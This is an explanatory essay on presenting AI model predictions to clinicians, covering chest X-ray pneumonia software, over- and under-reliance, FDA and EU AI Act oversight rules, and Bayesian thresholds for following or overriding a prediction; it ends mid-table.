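# Showing a model's prediction as help with a decision, and how people decide whether to follow it

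## How a prediction is shown to someone who must decide

A doctor in an emergency department has a chest X-ray on her screen and must decide whether the patient has pneumonia. Software in the hospital's image archive has already analysed the X-ray. She sees the name of a finding and a score next to it, and a coloured box over the lower right lung. She makes the diagnosis and can choose whether to follow the software's prediction.

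Showing someone a model's prediction is the simplest way for an AI system to help with a decision. The prediction is the model's output for one case. The decision-maker, the person who has to choose, either follows the prediction by making a final decision that agrees with it, or overrides it. Her own judgement is what she concludes, or would have concluded, without the prediction. Lenders, courts and employers get predictions in much the same form.

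### From the X-ray to the diagnosis

Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system of this kind in routine use at a teaching hospital in Mardin, Türkiye. Every X-ray goes automatically to the software, which scores each of eight findings from 1 to 100. One of the eight is consolidation, lung tissue filled with fluid or pus instead of air, which is the usual sign of pneumonia on an X-ray. The manufacturer has fixed the cut-off so that only scores above 50 count as positive. For positive findings, the software draws a box around the suspicious region and prints the score beside it. The median wait for the results was four minutes.

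The cut-off turns a score into a label, which loses some information because scores of 49 and 3 both become "negative". Someone also has to choose the cut-off, and a lower one catches more pneumonia but raises more false alarms. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* tested one commercial product at two cut-offs, the default for finding abnormalities and a more conservative one for setting normal X-rays aside. The same image can therefore get different labels from the same model.

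The software in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* could show the same finding on screen as a heat map, with red for a high score and blue for a low one, or as a plain outline.

The doctor must still compare the prediction with her own judgement. She may know things the model doesn't use, such as the fever, the blood count or last month's X-ray. It also matters when she sees the prediction. According to *Bladder Cancer Treatment Response Assessment in CT using Radiomics with Deep-Learning*, the clinician can commit to an assessment before seeing the prediction or have it in view from the start. If she sees it from the start, not even she can be certain what she would have concluded alone.

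In interviews for *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, staff at a tuberculosis screening project in Manila described comparing the software's score and heat map with their own reading. They said they felt surer of their reading when the two matched, and went back to the patient's case and looked harder when they differed. These are the staff's own accounts, so experiments are needed to find out how often people actually work this way.

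### What a prediction can look like

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, call a model's prediction "the most natural form of assistance for decision making". In their example, a model predicts a diagnosis from patient information, and a doctor follows it or settles on a different one. They make this claim at the start of a classification and don't argue for it there.

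Their paper surveys experiments in which people made decisions with AI help. They searched conference proceedings from 2018 to 2021, kept more than 80 papers (the abstract gives "over 100"), and recorded the task, the type of help and the measure of success in each. Experts seldom took part, even where the task called for expertise, and the survey predates ChatGPT. It is a good summary of what researchers had tried by 2021. "Natural" is a reasonable description of the minimum that a model can offer, but a count of study designs cannot show whether that minimum is also good help.

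Lai and colleagues sort predictions by their form, illustrated here with medical examples. A prediction can be a yes or no, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. It can be one of several classes, such as bacterial pneumonia, heart failure or a collapsed lung as the cause of breathlessness. It can be a number, such as a 30% risk that the patient will need intensive care. Or it can be a top answer followed by alternatives, such as pneumonia, then a clot in the lung, then heart failure. Most of the systems in their survey showed only the top answer. Sixteen of the papers did not study predictions as a form of help, in some cases because the researchers wanted to leave people as much of the decision as possible.

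All of these describe the state of the patient. "Pneumonia" is a claim about someone's lungs that a CT scan can support or refute, whereas "give antibiotics" is advice that rests partly on a judgment of how bad it would be to treat a healthy person or leave a sick one untreated. A doctor can agree that the patient has pneumonia and still withhold antibiotics because the infection looks viral. The literature often blurs this distinction. Lai and colleagues write of a "prediction or recommendation", and many papers use "AI advice" for both. The distinction is clearer in clinical informatics, where *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* lists diagnosing and managing as separate levels of support.

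An explanation gives grounds for a prediction, such as the symptoms that counted most towards it. Lai and colleagues group explanations with the confidence score, the probability that a model attaches to its own prediction, because both are meant to help the decision-maker judge whether to follow the prediction. Some deep learning models are overconfident, according to the survey, so a score of 90% may not mean that the model is right nine times in ten. The coloured box on the X-ray is partly a prediction, since it marks where the model locates the pneumonia, and partly an explanation, since it shows the doctor where to check.

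A chatbot that lists possible diagnoses fits the same description, although it looks quite different. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Some of them first saw text from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. Depending on the group, this was a single best guess in about 60 words, five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each, or a chain of reasoning that ended in a diagnosis. The radiologists then typed in their own diagnoses. Apart from the prose, the three formats are a class, a top answer with alternatives, and a class with an explanation. The prose puts the prediction and explanation in the same paragraph, so the reader has to separate them.

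Older diagnostic programs and chatbots can both give a doctor a ranked list of possible diagnoses, so they can be scored on the same scale. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) tested three systems on 36 difficult cases: early-2024 versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and DXplain, a diagnostic program from the 1980s that the researchers' own laboratory built and still maintains. With laboratory results included, the correct diagnosis was in DXplain's top 25 in 26 cases, ChatGPT's in 23 and Gemini's in 21, differences too small to rule out chance. Those chatbot versions are long out of date, but the format is the same, and a doctor uses a chatbot's list differently from DXplain's only when she starts asking follow-up questions.

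### Right and wrong, alone and together

Counts from the Mardin study illustrate prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. All 920 patients had a CT scan within four hours of the X-ray, and the scan was taken as the correct answer. The scans showed consolidation in 249 patients, and that share, 27.1%, is the prevalence. The software flagged 186 of the 249, so its sensitivity, the proportion of people with the condition whom it flags, was 74.7%. It left 635 of the 671 patients without consolidation unflagged, so its specificity, the proportion of people without the condition whom it does not flag, was 94.6%.

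These figures don't transfer well to other settings. Doctors order CT scans for patients they worry about, so the disease is more common among those patients than in an ordinary queue, where a larger share of the alarms would be false. Sensitivity also depends on what counts as the disease. In *Clinical Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Pneumonia*, a different commercial algorithm detected 58.3% of pneumonias among emergency patients with fever and respiratory symptoms, but 81.7% of the pneumonias that were visible on the X-ray.

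Damar and Yaman also had an emergency physician read the same 920 X-rays without seeing the software's output or any information about the patients. The physician and the software can each be right or wrong about an X-ray, which gives four combinations. Damar and Yaman report how the patients with consolidation divide among these four, and the division for the other patients can be calculated from their other figures.

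| Own judgement | Prediction | Patients | If the doctor follows | If she keeps her own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 696 | Right | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 125 | Right | Wrong: under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | 75 | Wrong: over-reliance | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 | Wrong | Wrong |

Over-reliance is following a wrong prediction when one's own judgement was right, and under-reliance is rejecting a right prediction when one's own judgement was wrong. The physician in Mardin never saw the predictions, so neither happened there. The table shows only what the physician could have gained or lost by following them.

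Everything turns on the 200 patients in the middle rows. Where doctor and software agree, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, an observer cannot infer reliance, because the doctor would have made the same decision anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds this into its definition. The reliance level is

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

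where $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ the prediction and $y^{H}$ the human judgement: how often the decision-maker sides with the model, counting only the cases where the two differ. Not every experiment measures it this way. Spitzer and colleagues count as "adherence" any match between the radiologist's final diagnosis and the model's, so their figure includes agreement that the model did not cause.

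With the Mardin numbers, a doctor who always follows the software ($\gamma = 1$) gets 821 patients right, the same as the software alone. One who never follows it gets 771. If she follows it in 125 of the 200 disagreements, and those are the 125 where the software is right, she gets 896. If she picks the 125 blindly, she can expect about 802, which is worse than always following the software. Her reliance level is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whether she can tell a good prediction from a bad one.

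Complementarity means that a person with the prediction does better than either the person or the model alone. Here, the doctor would have to get more than 821 cases right. If she keeps her answers where she and the model agree, she would have to settle more than 125 of the 200 disagreements correctly, or over 62.5%.

Papers define over-reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts any acceptance of incorrect advice, whereas *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* counts it only if the person was right beforehand. The narrower definition seems better for measuring harm, since a doctor who was going to be wrong anyway loses nothing by following the advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that all these definitions judge a choice by its outcome, so a doctor who sensibly defers to a more accurate model can still be counted as over-relying when the model happens to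 be wrong. The paper proposes judging the strategy instead, by whether the person or the model could be expected to do better, which is a question for the rule on when to follow a prediction.

### Half a century of diagnostic software

Doctors were getting predictions from computers long before deep learning. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* describes an early clinical system, a 1971 program at Leeds University for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications* lists some successors, including MYCIN, which diagnosed infections and selected a therapy, INTERNIST-1 for internal medicine, and DXplain. Such programs used medical knowledge that people had written down as rules and disease profiles, and a doctor typically had to enter the patient's findings by hand. *Diagnostic omission errors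 in acute paediatric practice* suggests that they achieved less in practice than simple reminder systems largely because they were not connected to the patient's electronic record. According to *Opportunities and challenges of computer aided diagnosis in new millennium*, the University of Chicago began systematic work in the early 1980s on software that marks suspicious spots on medical images, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a commercial version for mammograms. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that by 2016 more than 92% of US facilities with digital mammography had such a system, although several studies had found no gain in diagnostic accuracy. Present-day classifiers like the one in Mardin learn from example images, and language models take the case notes as ordinary text, so the doctor gets a list of diagnoses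 without typing in the findings one at a time.

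## Why a prediction is the default form of help

Lai and colleagues call a prediction the most natural form of help. They could mean that it is natural to build, because developers who have trained a model already have one and know how to test it. They could also mean that it is natural to use, because it suits the way a doctor reaches a decision. Many things that are easy to make are awkward to use, so a reason to believe the first claim isn't by itself a reason to believe the second.

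A prediction may be the default partly because it is natural to build. A trained model already outputs one, and developers can measure its accuracy before anyone relies on it. A prediction may also be natural to use because it resembles a colleague's second opinion, takes seconds to read, and leaves the doctor to weigh the consequences. Another possible reason is that the doctor keeps authority and responsibility, which matters to hospitals and lawmakers at least as much as it does to her.

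### What makes a prediction easy to build

Developers usually make a diagnostic model by supervised learning. They collect cases with known answers, say 50,000 chest X-rays that each carry the label "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and run a procedure that adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make its errors on those cases as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

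Here $x_i$ is an X-ray, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's output and $\ell$ a measure of how far the output is from the label. When a new patient's X-ray $x$ comes in, the model computes the prediction $f_\theta(x)$, which is an estimate of the X-ray's label. The developers then have little left to do beyond choosing a cut-off and putting the prediction on the screen.

Other kinds of help take more work to develop. A program could point out that the edge of the heart looks blurred, which can be a sign of pneumonia in the lung next to it, and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. To train it, developers would need X-rays with the blurred edges marked. In *Beyond End Predictions*, Buçinca, Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) expect that better forms of help may require new datasets with labels for such intermediate steps instead of the final answer.

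The available labels also shape what models predict. Lai and colleagues found many experiments on predicting whether defendants will reoffend, because popular datasets on that question are easy to get. They found relatively few on hiring, despite public debate about the harm AI could do there, and attributed this to a lack of data. The fact that a model predicts something is therefore weak evidence that any decision-maker asked for that prediction.

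Convenience can't be the whole explanation, though. In eleven of the surveyed papers, researchers made up some or all of the model's outputs by hand, a method known as Wizard of Oz. They could have invented almost any kind of help with about the same effort, yet in eight of the eleven they still showed people a prediction. They may only have been imitating existing systems, but the choice at least suggests that researchers also thought of a prediction as the obvious thing to offer.

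The argument from convenience is also weaker for language models. Developers train a language model to continue text, so a diagnosis is only one of many things a doctor can get from it. She can just as easily ask for a summary of the notes, a list of missing tests or the best case against her own diagnosis. Some newer X-ray products have also moved away from single findings. According to *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2026 gave its Breakthrough Device designation to at least two generative tools that draft a preliminary report on a chest X-ray for a radiologist to review. The designation speeds up development and review but doesn't mean that the FDA has cleared the product for sale. A draft report still contains predictions, such as "consolidation in the right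 lower lobe", but the radiologist reads them in a document that she is supposed to correct.

### Testing the model and testing the help

Developers can measure how accurate a model's predictions are before any doctor sees them. They test the model on cases it wasn't trained on and count how often its predictions match the known answers. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from these counts. A hospital choosing between two products can at least ask for their error rates on the same X-rays. Hints and lists of things to consider are harder to score because there are no known answers to compare them with.

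The method needs a right answer to compare with. Lai and colleagues point out that some decisions, such as whether a comment is toxic, have no answer that everyone would accept. This is usually less of a problem in diagnosis. Lai and colleagues also warn that, because accuracy can change from one setting to another, the accuracy figure people see may not match the accuracy they experience.

The gap between the model's accuracy and the accuracy of the doctor who uses it is larger. In the Mardin example, the doctor's accuracy depended on what she decided when her judgment differed from the software's prediction. Developers can't measure that by testing the software alone on a stored dataset. They need an experiment with doctors, which costs more.

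Measuring a model's performance also depends on the model having a fixed set of outputs, as the Mardin software does. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that officials at FDA's device centre don't consider it practical to test every possible input to products that accept open-ended questions and can answer similar ones differently. They are exploring an approach closer to how clinicians qualify, in which a product would be benchmarked on knowledge and safety and then evaluated in real or realistic clinical conditions. A chatbot that writes "most likely pneumonia" is giving a prediction, but its developers can't show how reliable it is as simply as the makers of an X-ray classifier can.

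### Was it only convenience?

Buçinca and colleagues think decision aids show predictions by default mainly because such aids are easy to build. They use the term "ML-first" for building an aid around a single machine learning model and whatever data are readily available, and they argue that this approach "has emerged primarily out of convenience". On their account, deep learning made it feasible to go directly from raw data to a final answer, and developers then showed people the answer without first finding out what those people needed.

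Buçinca and colleagues want developers to start by studying decision-makers at work. In one of their examples, researchers studied social workers in child welfare, asking what made the existing AI tools hard to use and trying out other designs. In another, from aviation, researchers suggested that pilots might trust a tool more if it helped them keep track of the situation around the aircraft than if it recommended a decision. Buçinca and colleagues expect that what a doctor would ask for may well differ from one task to the next.

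*Beyond End Predictions* is a short position paper, and most of its evidence concerns the results of showing people predictions. Buçinca and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed wrong predictions, and they note that complementarity is still hard to achieve. They don't document how developers settled on predictions as the form of help. The history also doesn't fit their account very well, because programs like MYCIN were giving doctors diagnoses decades before deep learning, and writing out the rules for those programs was very inconvenient. The developers may have chosen diagnosis because it looked like the hard and important part of a doctor's work.

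The other half of the objection is still unanswered. Early developers thought diagnosis was important, but that didn't show that doctors wanted a program to do it for them, and neither does the convenience of supervised learning. A form of help that began as a by-product could still be useful, but how easy it is to build isn't evidence either way.

### A second opinion from a machine

A prediction is a familiar kind of help because it resembles advice from another person. Doctors often ask a colleague to look at an X-ray, listen to the answer and then decide for themselves. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge–advisor system. The judge is responsible for the decision and makes it alone. The advisor gives information or an opinion but, unlike a committee member, has no vote. The advisor doesn't have to be senior or more expert, so a friend who comments on a choice of flat is an advisor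 too.

Researchers mostly study advice-taking in laboratory experiments. They randomly assign people to be either the advisor or the judge, who makes the decision, and vary one thing at a time, such as how confident the advisor sounds or whether the judge has to pay for the advice. If the judge answers both before and after seeing the advice, researchers can measure how much the answer changed. The same method works when the advisor is software, so researchers can use it almost unchanged to study AI predictions.

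Dalal and Bonaccio (2010) distinguished four kinds of advice: recommending an option, recommending against one, giving information about the options without favouring any, and helping the decision-maker work out how to decide. People in their research liked information best. A doctor may therefore prefer a colleague who points out that the lower lobe looks denser than last month to one who just says "pneumonia". The finding is evidence against the idea that people naturally want a verdict from an advisor, though the kind of advice they like may not make them more accurate.

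A second opinion is worth having when the advisor makes different mistakes from the judge. The Mardin figures are encouraging because the software was right about most of the patients whom the physician got wrong. How much the mistakes differ depends partly on where the model's training labels came from. Lai and colleagues distinguish between tasks where a model learns to emulate people and tasks where it can discover something they don't know. If radiologists labelled the X-rays, the model learns to read them as radiologists do, including their errors. If the labels came from CT scans or from what later happened to the patients, the model may pick up patterns that radiologists miss. Lai and colleagues think people have less to gain from AI help on emulation tasks, but an emergency doctor on a night shift might welcome a model that reads X-rays as well as an average radiologist.

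The software is least like a colleague when the doctor disagrees with it, because she can ask a colleague what he saw, but a bare prediction comes with no reasons she can question. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model in which such a disagreement can have two causes. Either the AI has detected something that the doctor overlooked (an attention difference), or both have detected the same thing and interpret it differently (a comprehension difference).

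Suppose a doctor notices one shadow on an X-ray, takes it for an old scar, and concludes that the patient has no pneumonia. The software predicts pneumonia. Either it has detected another shadow that she missed, or it has interpreted the one she saw as a sign of pneumonia. In the theoretical model, the doctor and the AI can both miss a feature but never see one that isn't there, so a shadow she missed always changes her mind. If they disagree only about what the shadow she saw means, she changes her mind only when she is sufficiently worse than the AI at interpreting it.

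Some made-up numbers show what follows. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the software found a new shadow, in which case the probability of pneumonia is 80%. There is a 40% chance that it is counting the old one, in which case the probability is 40%. If she sees only the word "pneumonia", she has to average the two:

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.64$$

Since 64% is more than half, she follows the prediction every time and is right in 64 of 100 such cases. If the software also draws a box around the shadow it relied on, she follows the prediction when the box marks something new and keeps her own diagnosis when the box is on the scar. She then follows the prediction in 60 of the 100 cases, but she is right in 72 of the 100 ($0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.72$).

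The bare prediction is thus more persuasive and less accurate. Li and colleagues call the persuasive part the averaging effect, because the cases where the software has found something new make it more credible in the cases where it hasn't. They show that hiding the AI's reasons can improve accuracy, but only if the doctor is worried about how skilled she looks, or can order another test and is more inclined to do so when she can't see those reasons. Without either consideration, freely available extra information can't make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average. The model treats doctors as ideal reasoners, and it remains to be seen how far actual doctors behave like them.

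### Reading it in seconds

A digital chest X-ray has millions of pixels, and an intensive care patient's record can hold thousands of measurements. A doctor can read a prediction such as "consolidation, 87" in a second or two. This speed is a clear advantage when she would otherwise never get through the data, and it is probably the best argument that a prediction is a natural form of help.

But if she checks the prediction, she loses most of the time it saves, because she has to study the X-ray about as carefully as she would have without it to find out whether the software is right about consolidation. A short prediction is also easy to accept without checking. Buçinca and colleagues report that people tend to over-rely on wrong recommendations partly because they don't engage with the material, and that showing a final prediction shifts their attention from the case to the AI. They also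 worry that doctors who keep reading answers will learn less and eventually lose some of their skill.

A short output also doesn't show what information went into it, which a colleague would normally mention. If the doctor doesn't know that the model has already used the patient's white cell count, she may raise her estimate a second time because the count is high.

Researchers studying older decision aids distinguished suggestive guidance, which recommends a choice, from informative guidance, which supplies relevant facts without implying what to do. *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger, 2021) cites an experiment by Montazemi and colleagues in which suggestive guidance worked better on less complex tasks and informative guidance worked better on more complex ones. If the same holds for diagnosis, a one-word answer would be most useful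 for straightforward X-rays, where a doctor needs the least help.

### Estimating what is the case and weighing what to do

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb offer a more ambitious reason in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They define prediction as using available information to produce missing information, and judgement as working out how much the possible outcomes are worth. They argue that machines have made prediction cheap, which raises the value of human judgement, because a prediction is of little use to someone who doesn't know what she wants. In ordinary use, "judgement" also covers a doctor's opinion on whether a patient has pneumonia, so "weighing the consequences" is a clearer name for what they mean here.

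A doctor has two patients, and a model gives each a 20% probability of bacterial pneumonia. One is 84 and has heart failure. The doctor considers leaving pneumonia untreated in this patient twenty times as bad as giving antibiotics needlessly. If she withheld antibiotics from 100 such patients, the 20 with pneumonia would add up to 400 units of harm. If she treated all 100, the 80 without pneumonia would add up to 80 units, so she treats. The other patient is a healthy 30-year-old who can come back tomorrow, so she puts the ratio at three to one. For 100 patients like this one, withholding antibiotics would do 60 units of harm and treating would still do 80, so she waits. Her decisions differed because she judged how bad each mistake would be for each patient, which the model had no information about.

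This division of labour is attractive, and it would make a prediction natural to use as well as to build, but it works only if the doctor gets a probability. A plain "positive" or "negative" depends on a cut-off, and Li and colleagues note that developers usually adjust the cut-off to balance the harm of false alarms against the harm of misses. Whoever sets it has therefore already weighed the consequences, in the same way for every patient. If the 84-year-old and the 30-year-old both scored just below the cut-off, both would be labelled negative, although the doctor would want to treat the 84-year-old.

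The division also leaves out what the doctor can usually add about the patient's condition, having felt his forehead and listened to his chest. In the model of Li and colleagues, the doctor and the AI both examine and interpret the features, so they do the same job. Li and colleagues write that the AI "performs the core cognitive task of judgment". The doctor then has to combine two estimates of the same thing before she can weigh any consequences. This is harder than the simple version of the division suggests, and a prediction doesn't include instructions for doing it.

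A prediction can also imply a recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues use Silver's term "quasi-suggestive guidance" for output that recommends nothing explicitly but from which a person can directly infer what to do. For example, labeling a coughing, feverish patient's X-ray "consolidation" comes close to recommending antibiotics. The doctor can still weigh the consequences, but she can also skip that step without noticing.

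### Leaving the decision with the doctor

The remaining reason is that a prediction leaves the decision to a person. Lai and colleagues explain that full automation is often undesirable in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice because of safety, ethical and legal concerns. If software made the diagnosis and acted on it, someone would have to work out who was responsible for its mistakes. When a doctor decides after seeing the software's prediction, the doctor still signs the diagnosis and the hospital can keep its existing arrangements. This makes a prediction easy to introduce, though it may still be hard to use well.

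American law gives software of this kind a special status, under conditions. FDA regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless it meets four criteria that Congress wrote into the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, is the agency's current guidance on how it interprets them. To escape regulation as a device, the software must satisfy all four:

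1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, for example symptoms, laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it when she decides about a patient.

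To support independent review, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, which data they used and how it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the output show the doctor relevant facts about the individual patient and any missing or unexpected values in the input. Developers may achieve the same goal in other ways, but "pneumonia, 87" with nothing else on the screen or in the documentation would hardly be enough.

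A bare prediction also fits the criterion about recommendations badly. FDA considers that software giving one specific diagnosis goes beyond supporting a professional, whereas software giving a list of options, ranked or not, does not. When only one option is clinically appropriate, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The exemption therefore covers a single top answer, the most common form of prediction in research, less readily than a list of options.

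The X-ray software in the running example doesn't qualify because it analyses an image, so it remains a device under FDA oversight however good the explanations it provides. An American diagnostic program therefore has to allow independent review only if it is to stay outside device regulation.

FDA also excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. A program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify for the exception for single outputs, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours can't. One reason FDA gives is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, which the agency says increases in urgent situations. FDA therefore expects the least checking from emergency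 doctors, who gain the most from a prediction they can read in two seconds.

FDA's non-binding discussion paper on generative devices, published in August 2026, sorts software partly by how strongly its output pushes towards an action. According to Mondaq's summary, a function that only gives a risk score would be treated differently from one that issues a strongly worded instruction. That would give some official weight to the distinction between estimating what is true and recommending what to do.

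Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly in connection with systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. A doctor with a prediction on her screen is a typical case. The American criterion concerns the basis of a recommendation, while Article 14 puts more emphasis on a person's ability to overrule the system.

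The duty doesn't apply yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including human oversight, when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (overview by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL). According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the administration of justice. For products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

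Even then, the rules may not cover some diagnostic software. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards, though separate provisions apply to systems that public authorities use. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* adds that the Omnibus limits certain requirements of the AI Act where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those requirements, so it isn't yet settled exactly which ones will apply to X-ray software.

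Under both sets of rules, the doctor makes the decision, but her formal right to overrule the software is not enough. That seems correct. On Parasuraman and colleagues' ten-level scale of automation, the human remains in charge of the decision at the first five levels. Schemmer and colleagues, who cite this scale, argue that automation bias and loss of skill can set in even at those levels. A doctor may have full authority over the diagnosis and still, in practice, mostly confirm what the software suggests.

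Their own proposal is to withhold the prediction and show only material that would normally explain it. In their example, a bank employee deciding on a loan sees which facts about the applicant mattered most to the model, or similar past applications and their outcomes, or how much higher the applicant's income would have to be for the model's decision to change. The last of these largely reveals the prediction. A radiologist might similarly see earlier X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. Experiments with other forms of help can test whether people decide better this way.

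Some studies had already left the prediction out, and Lai and colleagues give two explanations for those in their survey. In some, the researchers wanted to learn how people understood or judged the model and never had them make the whole decision. Participants might see an explanation and guess what the model had predicted, or judge whether the model was fair. These studies don't test whether a prediction is good help. In others, the researchers withheld the prediction to leave people as much control over the decision as possible. They evidently believed that people give up some control by seeing a prediction, even if they are free to ignore it. That belief is hard to reconcile with the idea that showing a prediction leaves the decision entirely with the doctor.

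## When following the prediction is the right choice

A doctor who has examined a patient and then sees the software's prediction has two pieces of evidence about whether the patient has pneumonia. She has to combine them into one probability, then decide whether it is high enough to give antibiotics. Following the prediction means treating the patient if it is positive and not treating if it is negative.

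The right choice is the one that does the least harm on average, given what the clinician knows when she makes it, even if it turns out badly for a particular patient.

### From the prediction to the decision

The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that he doesn't. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' theorem then takes the doctor from her odds before the prediction (the prior odds) to her odds after it (the posterior odds):

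$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the prediction when the disease is present divided by its probability when the disease is absent. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives it as sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a negative one. Suppose the pneumonia model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The ratio is then 0.90/0.15 = 6 for a positive result and 0.10/0.85 ≈ 0.12 for a negative one.

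Next she weighs the consequences. Let $c_{FP}$ be the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have pneumonia and $c_{FN}$ the harm of leaving pneumonia untreated, each compared with the correct decision. If $p$ is her new estimate, treating has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and not treating has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. She should treat when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}}$$

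The action threshold is the probability at which the two options are equally good. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea to medicine in 1975, and the threshold also applies to actions other than treatment, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. In weighing the options, *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* allows for money, distress and lost opportunities as well as medical harms.

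If a missed pneumonia is four times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics, the doctor should treat when the probability of pneumonia is above 20% (odds of 1 to 4). Three doctors with different patients might use the same model as follows.

| Own estimate | Prediction | New estimate | Right decision | The prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Positive | 40% | Treat | Follow |
| 2% | Positive | 11% | Don't treat | Override |
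| 70% | Negative | 21.5% | Treat | Override |

When the model predicts pneumonia, a doctor who had put the chance of pneumonia at 10% should follow the prediction, but a doctor who had put it at 2% should not. A doctor who had put it at 70% should override a negative prediction, even though she thinks the prediction is probably right. After seeing it, she still thinks there is a 21.5% chance that the patient has pneumonia, and a 21.5% chance of missing pneumonia is slightly worse than a 78.5% chance of a needless prescription.

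This model can therefore change the right decision only for doctors whose initial estimate is between about 4% and 68%. A positive prediction raises an estimate of 4% to the 20% threshold, and a negative one lowers an estimate of 68% to the same threshold. Doctors within that range should follow the prediction, while others can decide without looking at it.

The probability needed to justify treatment depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable because it can kill quickly, with a suspicious spot on the lung, where they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy. For the 84-year-old with heart failure, whose doctor thought missing an infection was twenty times as bad as giving needless antibiotics, the threshold is just under 5%. For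 the healthy 30-year-old, where the ratio was three to one, it is 25%.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated this ratio from radiologists' decisions. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding on a chest X-ray and said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. For the study's two main findings, the median radiologist behaved as if a false positive were half as bad as a false negative, which puts the threshold at about 33%. With that threshold, the doctor whose probability fell from 70% to 21.5% should follow the negative prediction after all.

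The same rule works for a score, which carries more information than a label. *Likelihood ratios* recommends a separate ratio for each range of test results, ideally supplied by the manufacturer. The software in Mardin counts every score above 50 as positive, but a score of 95 would presumably have a much higher ratio than a score of 51. A doctor near her threshold might therefore be right to follow the prediction at 95 and override it at 51.

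### Evidence that the doctor has already counted

The ratio of 6 is an average over all patients. Using it for a particular patient assumes that the prediction is independent of what the doctor already knows, both among patients with pneumonia and among those without it. Within each group, the patients who worry the doctor most must be no more likely than the others to get a positive prediction. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* notes that this assumption greatly simplifies combining several diagnostic tests, and that researchers can check it when they know who had the disease.

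The assumption is reasonable if the doctor's estimate comes from the patient's fever and cough and the model uses only the X-ray. It fails if she has also looked at the X-ray. Suppose she saw a shadow on the lung and already counted it in her 10%. The model's positive prediction may be based mostly on the same shadow.

In a made-up example with 1,000 patients who have pneumonia and 1,000 who don't, the model has the same overall sensitivity and specificity as before.

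| | Positive predictions, pneumonia | Positive predictions, no pneumonia | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
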